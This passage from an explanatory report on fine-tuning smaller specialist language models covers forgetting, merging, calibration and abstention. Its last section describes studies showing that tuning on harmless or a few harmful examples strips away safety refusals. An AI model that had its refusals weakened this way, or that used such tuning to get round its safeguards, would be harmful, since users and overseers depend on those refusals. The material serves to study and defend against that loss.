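Here β sets how much any difference from the starting model counts. The training program must also run the starting model on every example, which takes extra memory and time. The penalty acts only on the prompts in the training set, so if these all involve sorting English messages, it doesn't directly protect the model's Polish.

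In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They tuned it on questions and final answers in chemistry, physics and multilingual tasks. Updating only some of the layers kept the model's behaviour closer to its starting point than full fine-tuning did, and preserved its reasoning better. Changing the strength of a KL penalty traded skill in the new domain against general ability, so a company can use the penalty to choose a balance between the two, but not to get both in full.

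The choice also affects any model that learns from the specialist. Tu and colleagues used their specialists to generate training data for new student models. The students' balance of domain skill and general ability closely matched the specialists', with a rank correlation of 0.96 over 27 evaluations.

Keeping the fine-tuned model close to the starting model works well only if the starting model already represents the task suitably. Yang and Park (2026) tested this with very small models in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They trained 278 models on geometric facts about cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities only from the Americas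 or only from elsewhere.

On new examples of the same kind, the median model was right 89 per cent of the time. On examples that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 per cent across models, and the models whose weights had changed least tended to do best. However, when Yang and Park penalised changes to the models' internal representation of the cities, models with a poor representation no longer learned the task well. The penalty reduced forgetting in the best of the four models they checked and made no difference in the other three. These are toy models, but the result is a reason to tune more than one base model and compare the tuned models on inputs unlike the training data before choosing a specialist.

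### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

Ordinary (supervised) fine-tuning trains a model on answers it is given. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *RL's Razor*, a 2025 paper by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, found that models trained with reinforcement learning lost less of their earlier abilities than models trained with supervised fine-tuning to the same performance on the new task. Across methods, the loss tended to be greater when the tuned model's output probabilities on the new task's inputs differed more from the starting model's, as measured by KL divergence.

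Suppose a model answers a question in one acceptable way 40 per cent of the time, in a second acceptable way 5 per cent of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Reinforcement learning could remove the wrong answers and keep the two acceptable ones in their old proportion. The tuned model's KL divergence from the starting model would then be ln(1/0.45), or 0.8. If every supervised example uses the second way, a model that learns it fully has a divergence of ln(1/0.05), or 3.0. Both models are now always right, but the supervised one has moved much further from the starting model. Supervised training can avoid this. When researchers chose the supervised answers in a toy task to keep the divergence as small as possible, the model forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

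Salesforce's results only partly support this idea. In *Salesforce Koa*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) tuned an open 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model to operate business software by calling *tools*, functions that look up or change records. They used reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, first on public and synthetic tasks and then on tasks built from Salesforce's own specifications. Separately, they tried supervised fine-tuning. The table gives results on BFCL, a public test of tool use. The last column shows how often a model correctly called no tool when none fitted the request.

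| Model | Overall (%) | Multi-turn tasks (%) | Memory (%) | Held back correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, before tuning | 64.7 | 54.1 | 52.9 | 71.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 65.0 | 53.3 | 57.4 | 67.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, first stage | 66.6 | 59.5 | 52.0 | 71.7 |
| Koa, after both stages | 64.3 | 57.5 | 54.6 | 62.7 |
| Koa, compressed to 8 bits | 63.9 | 53.5 | 50.8 | 63.8 |
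| GPT-4.1 | 54.0 | 38.9 | 23.9 | 86.5 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the model's score on holding back by almost 4 points. The first stage of reinforcement learning caused no loss, as *RL's Razor* would predict, but the second lowered the score by 9 points. The overall score hardly changed, because gains in other categories offset the loss, and Chen and colleagues conclude that Koa kept its general ability to use tools.

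A company that replaced GPT-4.1 with the compressed Koa would get a model that scores higher overall but is much more likely to call a tool when it shouldn't. Most of the 23-point gap in avoiding such calls existed before Salesforce did any fine-tuning, so better protection against forgetting would have closed only about a third of it.

Koa improved modestly on its intended work. It completed 87 per cent of Salesforce's 97 simulated business tasks, compared with 79 per cent for untuned Nemotron and 82 per cent for GPT-4.1, which completed about four fewer tasks than Koa. On a separate test of single replies, Koa's score for choosing functions rose from 71 to 85 per cent and its weighted average also rose, but the accuracy of its written text fell from 85 to 78 per cent.

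The two training methods are hard to compare directly because they used different training material, and the supervised run used a very low learning rate specifically to avoid forgetting. Nemotron had also already gone through reinforcement learning, and Chen and colleagues warn that their preference for reinforcement learning may not hold for a model that hasn't.

### Merging separately tuned models

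A company can also repair some of the damage after training by averaging the weights of the tuned model and the starting model. In the two-weight example, the halfway point between (1, 1) and (2, 2) is (1.5, 1.5). There, the task loss falls from 4 to 1, three quarters of the possible improvement, while the loss on the older ability rises to 0.25 instead of 1. Real networks don't behave this neatly, but averaging is easy to try because it needs no further training.

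The same idea can combine several specialists. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that T-Tech runs on its own servers. Six months after its release, the model handled half the traffic on the company's internal platform, 116 million requests a month from more than 200 applications. T-Tech first tuned the model on all its tasks together. It then trained three copies with reinforcement learning, one for general quality, one for following instructions and one for calling tools. Finally, it merged the copies by spherical interpolation, a kind of averaging that follows an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line.

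| Model | Company tasks | Following instructions (Russian) | Tool calls (English) | Tool calls (Russian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting model | 66.0 | 78.7 | 68.6 | 58.2 |
| General copy | 70.7 | 77.3 | 68.5 | 55.6 |
| Instruction copy | 64.3 | 82.7 | 68.2 | 59.8 |
| Tool copy | 62.7 | 78.4 | 72.3 | 66.7 |
| Merged model | 69.6 | 79.9 | 72.3 | 66.0 |
| One model trained on all three goals | 70.3 | 77.0 | 70.4 | 60.9 |

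Each copy improved at its own goal, but two of them got worse at the company's ordinary tasks, the tool copy by 3.3 points. The merged model kept about three quarters of the general copy's gain on those tasks, over 90 per cent of the tool copy's gains, and only 30 per cent of the gain in following instructions. Training one model on all three goals gave a slightly better score on company tasks and worse scores on the other two goals. A joint run that started from the general copy came close to the merged model, but needed 1.7 times the training budget.

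The order in which copies are merged matters, because the interpolation takes two models at a time. Combining the instruction and tool copies first gave an average of 69.0 on company tasks, while adding the tool copy last gave 65.1, lower than the shared starting model's score. T-Tech found the best order by trying them all. The copies also have to share an architecture, and T-Tech's copies all started from the same weights.

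T-Tech used other remedies within the separate runs. About 80 per cent of the general copy's training data was general material, and a stronger KL penalty kept that copy near its starting point. The tool copy had a fault like Koa's. Its reward counted only exact matches with the expected output, so calling a tool was the best strategy when in doubt. T-Tech corrected this by adding examples in which no tool applied.

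A few teams rolled back the new model because they needed software agents more capable than a model of its size could support. T-Tech's tests show similar limits. On a test of long conversations, the merged model scored 34.1 and an open model about seven times its size scored 46.2. On searching internal documents, they scored 0.56 and 0.67. The small model had scored only 29.3 and 0.48 before tuning, so tuning had improved both abilities. Protection against forgetting would therefore not have removed the limits these teams ran into.

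### Sensitivity to format and wording

Fine-tuning can preserve an ability in one prompt format and damage it in another. Fu and colleagues found that a model tuned on prompts without solved examples gradually lost its ability to use them, while a model tuned on prompts with examples could also answer without them. Christou and Tsoumakas, however, found that the scores of models tuned with examples fell sharply when the examples were removed. A company that may change its prompt should train on prompts with and without examples, as Fu and colleagues recommend, and test the model on both.

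Google had similar trouble with Gemini for Google. It scored 13 per cent higher than standard Gemini when writing code changes as search-and-replace blocks, but 6 per cent lower when writing them in the "unified diff" format, which marks each changed line with a prefix. Kini and colleagues also report that adding training data with long written-out reasoning steps, to improve the model's reasoning, made it worse at calling functions. They had fewer problems when they kept their internal data in the format used in Gemini's original training.

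LoRA can also make a model more sensitive to how a customer words a message. In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) break down what happens when a typo or paraphrase changes the model's internal representation of a prompt from *H* to *H* + ε. Leaving out the scaling factor, a layer tuned with LoRA then computes

$$(H+\varepsilon)(W+BA) = H(W+BA) + \varepsilon W + \varepsilon BA$$

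Tuning adds the term ε*BA* to the existing ε*W*. A large LoRA addition can magnify the effect of a small change in the prompt, although it can also cancel part of the original effect. Li and colleagues limit the size of the addition during training. They also penalise the parts of the output whose meaning changes most when the prompt changes, because a summary can stay nearly the same overall and still get one number or name wrong. They report that this made summaries more stable under typos, deleted words, synonyms and paraphrases, with competitive quality on clean prompts. The method requires an altered version of each training prompt and extra computation to compare it with the original.

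### When tuning makes a model more robust

Tuning can also remove a weakness in the starting model. In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) asked three open models to check worked solutions to simple equations. Some solutions followed the standard route, and others took an unusual but valid one, such as doubling both sides before simplifying. The untuned models judged most standard solutions correctly but rejected 76 to 85 per cent of the correct solutions that took an unusual route.

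The researchers then tuned each model with LoRA, once on explanations generated by a program and once on 4,000 examples with explanations that Google's Gemini 3 Flash had rewritten. The table shows how often each model correctly judged whether all the steps in a solution were valid, on a test with both sound and faulty solutions.

| Model and explanations | Standard route: before → after (%) | Unusual route: before → after (%) |
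|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Reasoning, Gemini | 96.1 → 98.3 | 63.4 → 96.8 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning, program | 96.1 → 73.0 | 63.4 → 61.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, Gemini | 98.2 → 89.6 | 54.1 → 76.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, program | 98.2 → 82.1 | 54.1 → 69.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, Gemini | 86.5 → 56.3 | 52.7 → 41.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, program | 86.5 → 78.3 | 52.7 → 77.9 |

Four of the six tuned models became better at judging unusual solutions, three of them by more than 20 points. Only one of the four did so without getting worse at judging standard solutions. Tuning on Gemini's explanations made Phi-4-Reasoning excellent but made Qwen3-14B worse on both kinds of solution. Tuning on the program's explanations made Phi-4-Reasoning too lenient, so that it accepted nearly every sound solution but also about half of the standard solutions that ended in a wrong answer.

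The best result shows that a specialist can be much more robust than the model it came from if it is trained on the kinds of variation it will encounter. The program-generated training set contained twice as many unusual solutions as standard ones, and the test used the same six kinds of unusual step as the training set. Mazdarani and Toxtli did not test kinds missing from the training data or measure whether the tuned models had lost any ability other than checking equations. They also trained each version only once.

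## Knowing when not to answer

A retailer that sorts thousands of messages a day can't check them all, so it will want the model's confidence to show which ones need a person. This only works if the model is well calibrated, so that about 80 per cent of the messages it sorts with 80 per cent confidence end up in the right queue. With the answers sorted into *M* groups by confidence, the expected calibration error (ECE) that Khan and Tiwari used is

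$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here group *m* contains *n_m* of the *N* answers, acc_*m* is the share of the group's answers that are right, and conf_*m* is their average confidence. The table shows the calculation for an invented example with 1,000 messages.

| Confidence group (%) | Messages | Average confidence (%) | Right (%) | Gap (points) | Gap × share of messages |
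|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70 | 100 | 60 | 55 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 70–90 | 200 | 80 | 70 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 90–100 | 700 | 97 | 90 | 7 | 4.9 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | | 7.4 |

The calibration error is 7.4 per cent. If the retailer sends the top group straight to the queues, there will be 70 mistakes rather than the 21 that the stated confidence implies.

A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. The model in the table is right on 82.5 per cent of all messages. If it gave every message a confidence of 82.5 per cent, its calibration error would be zero, but the retailer couldn't tell which messages to check. Researchers therefore often report the *Brier score* as well. For each answer, it adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), then averages these totals over all answers. The score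 is low only if the model generally gives high probabilities to the correct options.

### Confidence in three sizes of one model

In *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025) tested whether a smaller model's confidence means the same as a larger one's. They fine-tuned the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on the sentence-pair task that Stacey and Rei used and on deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Meta had trained each size separately, so the small models were not copies of the large one.

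| Task and model | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence, from probabilities (%) | Average confidence, stated in words (%) | Calibration error (%) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, 70B | 91.1 | 80.2 | 89.8 | 11.0 | 0.17 |
| Sentence pairs, 13B | 88.3 | 83.2 | 98.7 | 5.5 | 0.19 |
| Sentence pairs, 7B | 85.5 | 84.9 | 99.0 | 1.3 | 0.22 |
| Question pairs, 70B | 92.3 | 92.1 | 93.8 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
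| Question pairs, 13B | 89.1 | 90.7 | 98.8 | 1.7 | 0.16 |
| Question pairs, 7B | 89.0 | 90.4 | 99.0 | 1.4 | 0.16 |

The smallest model had the lowest calibration error on sentence pairs, where the largest was too cautious, but the largest did best on question pairs. Model size therefore doesn't predict calibration, and a confidence threshold that suits one size may not suit another. If people reviewed every sentence-pair answer below 90 per cent confidence, they would review 68 per cent of the 70B model's answers but only 47 per cent of the 7B model's.

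When asked to state their confidence as a percentage, the two smaller models gave about 99 per cent on average, whatever the task. A company that can't see the original model's probabilities may already be asking it for this percentage, and that method could stop working when a small specialist replaces it.

Rai and colleagues also used two explanation tools, LIME and SHAP, to find the three words that most influenced each answer. They measured the overlap between two models' lists by dividing the number of shared words by the number of different words across both lists, so lists with one word in common score 0.2 and lists with two in common score 0.5. For the 70B and 7B models, the average overlap was between 0.18 and 0.34, depending on the task and tool. This is weak evidence that the models rely on different words, because the two tools sometimes gave very different results. For the 70B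 and 13B models on sentence pairs, one tool gave 0.21 and the other 0.57. The study also has no baseline for normal variation, such as the overlap between two separately tuned copies of the same model.

### Correcting confidence with a single number

Khan and Tiwari corrected a compressed model's confidence with *temperature scaling*, which divides all the model's scores, or *logits*, by one fitted number called the temperature. This leaves the model's answers unchanged. A temperature above 1 lowers its confidence.

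They found the correction less reliable on unfamiliar inputs, and an example shows why. Suppose a model choosing between two queues is 95 per cent confident on familiar messages but right on only 88 per cent of them. Its scores for the two queues differ by ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. A confidence of 88 per cent requires a difference of 1.99, so the fitted temperature is 2.94/1.99, or about 1.48. The retailer then starts selling furniture. On messages about furniture, the model's uncorrected confidence is still 95 per cent, but only 60 per cent of its answers are right. The correction lowers its confidence to 88 per cent, which is still 28 points too high. These messages need a temperature of about 7.3, but the retailer can't work that out without labelled messages about furniture.

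### Calibration under shift in two small models

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, measured how much fine-tuning and temperature scaling help on familiar and shifted inputs. They used two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, as decision models and tuned both with LoRA and a KL penalty on four tasks: sorting news by topic, judging film reviews, answering yes/no questions about a passage, and answering science exam questions. They trained the smaller model on 2,000 examples and the larger on 1,000. They fitted the temperature on familiar data only.

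They then tested the models in nine shifted settings, including new subjects, a changed mix of topics and reworded options. The table shows results before tuning and after both tuning and temperature scaling.

| Inputs | 0.6B: accuracy (%) | 0.6B: calibration error (%) | 4B: accuracy (%) | 4B: calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 73.3 → 78.5 | 17.8 → 1.8 | 91.1 → 91.4 | 8.4 → 3.8 |
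| Bank requests, 77 options | 18.4 → 19.2 | 47.2 → 10.8 | 55.4 → 56.3 | 40.0 → 12.8 |
| Financial tweets, 20 options | 27.6 → 38.2 | 58.2 → 11.4 | 60.2 → 59.5 | 37.5 → 16.7 |
| MMLU exam questions | 43.4 → 46.5 | 34.6 → 9.5 | 71.0 → 71.3 | 26.0 → 7.7 |
| Average of nine shifted settings | 57.5 → 64.2 | 28.9 → 8.7 | 80.4 → 80.1 | 18.2 → 7.8 |

Fine-tuning helped the smaller model both on familiar tasks and under shift, which is evidence that narrow tuning doesn't always make a model more fragile. The larger model's accuracy hardly changed, but its calibration improved. Calibration error was still about five times as high under shift as on familiar tasks for the smaller model, and twice as high for the larger one.

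Tuning produced most of the smaller model's improvement in calibration. It cut calibration error under shift from 28.9 to 12.6 per cent, and temperature scaling then cut it to 8.7. For the larger model, tuning and temperature scaling each contributed about half of the improvement. A temperature fitted on familiar data can therefore reduce calibration error under shift, though a good deal remains.

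The table also gives a rough comparison of a specialist with a larger general-purpose model. Under shift, the tuned 0.6B model was much better calibrated than the untuned 4B model (a calibration error of 8.7 per cent, compared with 18.2) but much less accurate (64.2 per cent, compared with 80.4). A company that replaced the larger model with the smaller one would get more reliable confidence estimates but many more wrong answers. It could instead tune the larger model, which reduces its calibration error to 7.8 per cent with no real loss of accuracy.

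Better calibration lowered the smaller model's confidence to a more realistic level, but the model still got four in five bank requests wrong, too many to be useful. On the bank requests and financial tweets, between 30 and 60 per cent of the answers in its most confident 5 per cent were wrong. Much of the difficulty came from the number of options. In one test, the model classified 81 per cent of bank requests correctly when choosing among five kinds, but only 19 per cent when choosing among all 77.

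### Requests that fit none of the labels

A system should usually abstain, or decline to answer, when it receives an *out-of-scope request*, a reasonable request that none of its options covers. For example, a customer may ask the retailer, "Are you hiring in your warehouse?" when the only options are billing, delivery, returns and fraud.

A classifier with ten labels assigns one of them to any input, even a string of random letters. It computes a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100 per cent. Only the differences between the scores affect the probabilities. With four labels, scores of −4, −8, −9 and −9 give the first label a probability of 97 per cent, and so do scores of 9, 5, 4 and 4. The probabilities therefore can't show when every label fits badly.

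A specialist that writes its answer as text could write "none". But if every training example ends with one of the four queues, training raises the probability of those four answers and lowers the probability of any other, including "none". The retailer can simply tell the original model to answer "none" when no queue fits.

Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, introduced the dataset now known as CLINC150 to test this problem. It has 22,500 short requests covering 150 purposes, such as transferring money or asking for a joke, and 1,200 requests that fit none of them, such as "how are my sports teams doing". The researchers compared three ways of catching out-of-scope requests: adding a 151st label for them, declining whenever confidence fell below a threshold, and using a separate classifier to check each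 request first. The table shows results for BERT, the most accurate model on in-scope requests.

| Method | Ordinary requests sorted correctly (%) | Out-of-scope requests caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra label, 100 out-of-scope examples | 96.9 | 40.3 |
| Extra label, 250 out-of-scope examples | 96.7 | 59.2 |
| Confidence threshold | 96.2 | 52.3 |
| Separate check, 250 out-of-scope examples | 94.4 | 46.5 |
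| Separate check, with Wikipedia sentences added | 96.0 | 40.4 |

If one request in ten is out of scope, then in every 1,000 requests the first version makes about 28 mistakes on the 900 ordinary ones and about 60 on the 100 that are out of scope. A test set with only ordinary requests would miss about two thirds of these errors.

Adding real out-of-scope examples helped a good deal, but adding 14,750 sentences from Wikipedia did not, probably because they look nothing like a customer's request. Good examples are also hard to collect. When Larson and colleagues asked people to write out-of-scope requests, only about 69 per cent of what they wrote was out of scope.

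BERT is an old model, and newer ones may do better if the list of possible answers includes "none of the above". Saeed and colleagues tested this by offering 15 of the CLINC150 purposes plus that option, with half the requests out of scope. The untuned 4B model was right 86.8 per cent of the time, and tuning on the four unrelated tasks barely changed this. The same tuning raised the 0.6B model's accuracy from 68.0 to 71.5 per cent, but its calibration error was still 15.3 per cent, the highest across its nine shifted settings. Saeed and colleagues later trained both models on 300 labelled examples from this test, as part of a series of new tasks, and their accuracy reached about 88 and 96 per cent.

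A published CLINC150 score may not cover out-of-scope requests. According to *Agentic Clustering* (2026), two earlier studies that used language models to group the dataset's requests discarded the out-of-scope examples.

### What a certified threshold guarantees

A company that wants the model to abstain when an answer is likely to be wrong has to set a threshold for abstaining. Saeed and colleagues set it with a statistical method called Learn-then-Test. They split a set of labelled cases in half. They use the first half to fit a score that estimates the risk of a wrong answer from signals such as the model's highest probability, its margin and the number of options, and to propose several thresholds. On the second half, they test the thresholds in order, starting with the strictest.

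A threshold passes if the answered cases contain few enough errors to rule out, with 90 per cent confidence, a true error rate above the target. With a target of 10 per cent and 100 answered cases, a threshold passes with five errors and fails with six. If the true rate were 10 per cent, five or fewer errors would occur about 6 per cent of the time, and six or fewer about 12 per cent. Testing stops at the first failure, and the company uses the last threshold that passed.

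With at least 90 per cent probability, this procedure picks a threshold that keeps the error rate among answered cases at or below the target. This guarantee doesn't cover any single answer or the number of cases the model will answer, and a model that declines everything satisfies it. It assumes that the labelled cases and future inputs are *exchangeable*, which in practice means that they come from the same population. The new messages about furniture would break this assumption.

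Saeed and colleagues therefore counted how often the rule failed under shift. They tested each model 27 times, in nine settings after each of three training runs. When they used only the model's highest probability as the score, the error rate exceeded the 10 per cent target in 15 tests for the smaller model and 5 for the larger. The fitted risk score reduced these failures to 5 and 3, probably because a highest probability of 60 per cent means something different with two options than with 77. With the fitted score, the smaller model answered 38 per cent of shifted inputs and the larger 56 per cent. The full SHIFT-JEV method, which also applies a stricter threshold to inputs that look unfamiliar, did no better overall, with 4 failures for the smaller model and 6 for the larger.

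Stricter targets need more labelled data. With a target of 5 per cent, only one error in 100 answered cases is acceptable. The full method usually found no threshold that passed and declined almost every shifted input.

The remaining failures included confident mistakes. In a simulation with MMLU questions, the 4B model answered about two thirds of the questions and got 16 per cent of its answers wrong. Its error rate exceeded the 10 per cent target in all 50 runs. When the researchers removed the correct option, so that every answer was wrong, the full method still answered in about 60 per cent of cases.

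Confidence also doesn't help detect a change in only the mix of requests, because each message still looks familiar. Detectors based on confidence or on the text detected at most 1 per cent of such changes. A detector that compared how often the model had recently given each answer with the usual frequencies detected 95 per cent of them for the smaller model and 99 per cent for the larger. It raised false alarms in 6 per cent of unchanged streams for the smaller model and 10 per cent for the larger.

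### Whether tuning makes a model less willing to abstain

Models that write free text can abstain in more ways, such as asking for a missing detail. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. One example is a question about how much of a drug to give a dog, where the dose depends on the dog's weight but the weight isn't given. Another language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and agreed with human labels 88 per cent of the time.

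Size made almost no difference to how often Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters abstained, but two models further trained to reason step by step abstained 24 per cent less on average than the models they started from. One was DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, which DeepSeek made by tuning a Llama model on the outputs of its larger R1 model. The tuned models often invented the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite answer even after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it is not.

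These models are broad reasoners, but the likely cause also applies to narrow specialists. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that rewarding only correct answers encourages models to answer rather than abstain. They also compared successive training stages of another model, Tülu 3, and found that supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced its abstention on questions with missing details, possibly because the training data contained few such questions. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, but a specialist tuned on one fixed prompt may not follow added instructions.

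The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, but newer results also show no clear effect of size. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked 27 models about features added to the game Minecraft after the source documents ended. Larger models answered ordinary questions more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with admitting that the answer was missing. Some models instead denied that the new item existed. A company therefore has no strong reason to expect a specialist to be worse at abstaining just because it is smaller, and has more reason to look at the specialist's training data.

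Distillation can improve abstention if the training data include unanswerable questions. In *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026), 27 per cent of one student's training questions and 50 per cent of another's had no answer in the accompanying passage. The students abstained on 72 and 73 per cent of unanswerable test questions, more often than their strong teachers. However, the training and test questions came from the same dataset, SQuAD 2.0. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier evidence that abstention learned in one domain often doesn't carry over to another.

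*Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a recipe that a company could adapt. It tunes a 3-billion-parameter model on roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions are mathematics problems altered to leave out necessary information. For these, the model is trained to identify the missing information or ask for it instead of guessing.

Models tuned to abstain may also decline questions they could have answered, as *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes. If 5 per cent of the retailer's messages are out of scope, a specialist that declines 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of ordinary messages will decline 140 in every 1,000. Of those 140, 95 will be ordinary messages that belonged in one of the four queues.

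## Refusals, bias and safety after specialisation

A model *refuses* when it declines a request because the request is harmful, such as one for help with fraud or making weapons. This is different from abstaining because an answer is uncertain. Fine-tuning can make a model refuse less often even when the company's training examples contain nothing harmful.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the first clear demonstration that further training can weaken a model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, they found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer harmful requests after further training on harmless data, and that as few as ten deliberately harmful examples could undo its refusals. Companies can tune such models through a provider's interface without seeing the weights. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2024), warned that offering this service brings the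 risks of a closed model closer to those of an open one.

A likely reason for the loss is that almost all requests in business data should be answered, so training on that data rarely rewards the model for refusing.

The experiments below compare a model before and after tuning, so they show what tuning removes. They don't compare the refusals of a specialist built on a smaller model with those of the larger model it replaces.

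### Refusals lost to harmless data

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured the loss of safety in two open models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). They tuned each model on examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, then tested it on a standard set of harmful requests. GPT-4o mini judged whether each reply was unsafe. The table shows the share of unsafe replies, averaged over two training runs, and MMLU accuracy, a measure of general knowledge.

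| Model and tuning | Unsafe before tuning (%) | Unsafe after 100 examples (%) | Unsafe after 5,000 examples (%) | MMLU, before → after 5,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, full fine-tuning | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6 → 28.0 |
| Llama, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.6 → 65.3 |
| Qwen, full fine-tuning | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3 → 50.6 |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 74.3 → 71.7 |

Full fine-tuning on 100 examples updated the weights only 25 times, yet Llama's unsafe replies rose from 6 to 75 per cent. These runs also damaged general ability fairly badly, although Guo and colleagues describe that loss as mild by comparison. Llama's MMLU score fell to 55 per cent after 100 examples, and after 5,000 it was close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Gentler training might have reduced the damage to both safety and general ability.

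The LoRA results are more worrying for a company that tests only accuracy. After tuning on 5,000 examples, Llama had lost just three points on MMLU but gave unsafe replies to 45 per cent of harmful requests. Qwen, tuned in the same way, stayed close to its starting rate of unsafe replies. The result therefore depends heavily on the starting model, and a company can't predict it from the tuning method alone.

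Extra safety training beforehand didn't prevent the loss. Guo and colleagues trained versions of both models until they gave no unsafe replies. After full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the two Llama versions gave unsafe replies 60 and 86 per cent of the time. Choosing harmless examples whose effect on the weights conflicted least with safety helped only in part. It lowered the rate for standard Llama from 76 per cent to 53 or 67 per cent, depending on the selection method.

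Alpaca covers many kinds of instruction, but a specialist trains on only one. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) tuned the same Llama model with LoRA on narrower data. After training on school mathematics problems or medical exam questions, the model gave unsafe replies to between 33 and 39 per cent of the requests in three other sets. This is not far below the 45 per cent that Guo and colleagues found, so narrow, harmless data can cause a similar loss of safety.

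### Recognising harm without refusing

A model can stop refusing harmful requests even though it still recognises them. Suppose that, after reading a harmful request, a model gives a score of 12 to beginning a refusal and 9 to beginning an answer. If these are the only two options, it refuses 95 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning on harmless requests then raises the score for beginning an answer to 14, whatever the request. The refusal score has not changed, but the model now refuses only 12 per cent of the time.

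Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured, at each layer of the network, how strongly the model favoured words that open a refusal and words that open an answer. After tuning on 100 examples, the refusal signal still grew through the later layers, but the answering signal started to grow earlier and ended higher. They conclude that refusing depends on a narrow route from recognising a harmful request to declining it, and that tuning disrupts this route but leaves most of the recognition intact.

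Some of the paper's other evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Copying the last layer's internal state from the untuned model into the tuned one restored 97 per cent of the preference for refusing. But almost no computation follows the last layer, so this would probably have worked wherever the damage began. Refusals also became 11 times more sensitive to small changes in the last layer's weights, compared with 1.2 times for answers to science questions. A model is generally more sensitive in this sense on answers it has stopped giving, so the increase may partly result from the lost refusals.

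The ease with which refusals return is better evidence that the tuned model can still recognise harm. After tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten examples of refusals brought unsafe replies back to zero, and after tuning on 5,000, 50 were enough. A model that could no longer recognise harm would be unlikely to relearn it from so few examples. Even without further training, making each reply begin with an apology cut the rate of unsafe replies from 60 to 2 per cent in one version of Llama and from 86 to 35 per cent in another.

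A model repaired with ten refusals could, however, learn to refuse everything. Guo and colleagues tested the repaired models on multiple-choice and yes/no questions, which wouldn't show whether the models had begun to refuse ordinary requests. A company that adds refusals to its training data should also count how many harmless messages the specialist then refuses.

Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, looked for the same separation in three models that answer spoken questions. In each model, an *encoder* converts sound into input for a language model, and fine-tuning leaves the encoder unchanged. The researchers fine-tuned the models with LoRA on different shares of a set of harmless spoken questions, then played them 520 harmful requests. The table shows how often the models complied.

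| Model | Before tuning (%) | Random quarter of the data (%) | Random three quarters (%) | Quarter most similar to harmful requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6 | 5.4 | 32.7 | 58.1 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7 | 13.9 | 24.6 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2 | 5.2 | 11.0 | 30.1 |

The random samples are the closest to what a company would use. Training on them usually made models comply with more harmful requests, but the size of the increase varied widely, and training on a random half of the data slightly lowered compliance for Kimi-Audio. The paper's most striking figure, 87 per cent, comes from training Kimi-Audio on harmless recordings that the researchers chose because their wording was closest to that of harmful requests. An ordinary dataset would resemble that selection only by chance.

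In two of the models, the refusal signal in the later layers collapsed while the encoder stayed the same. Roh and colleagues call this recognition without refusal, but an unchanged encoder shows only that the language model receives the same input as before, not that it still recognises the harm. The refusal-signal measurement is also fragile for one model, because it compares requests the model had refused with those it had answered, and it had answered only one. A simpler and more convincing result is that adding a written instruction to refuse harmful requests, with no retraining, reduced compliance to nearly zero on this test for most of the models.

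Roh and colleagues believe that text models differ in that they lose the ability to recognise harmful requests as well as the tendency to refuse them. Guo and colleagues measured text models directly and found the opposite, so their result is the better guide here. Either way, a company may already have removed the instruction that would help from its prompt, since a shorter prompt is one of the savings from tuning.

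### A defence and its cost

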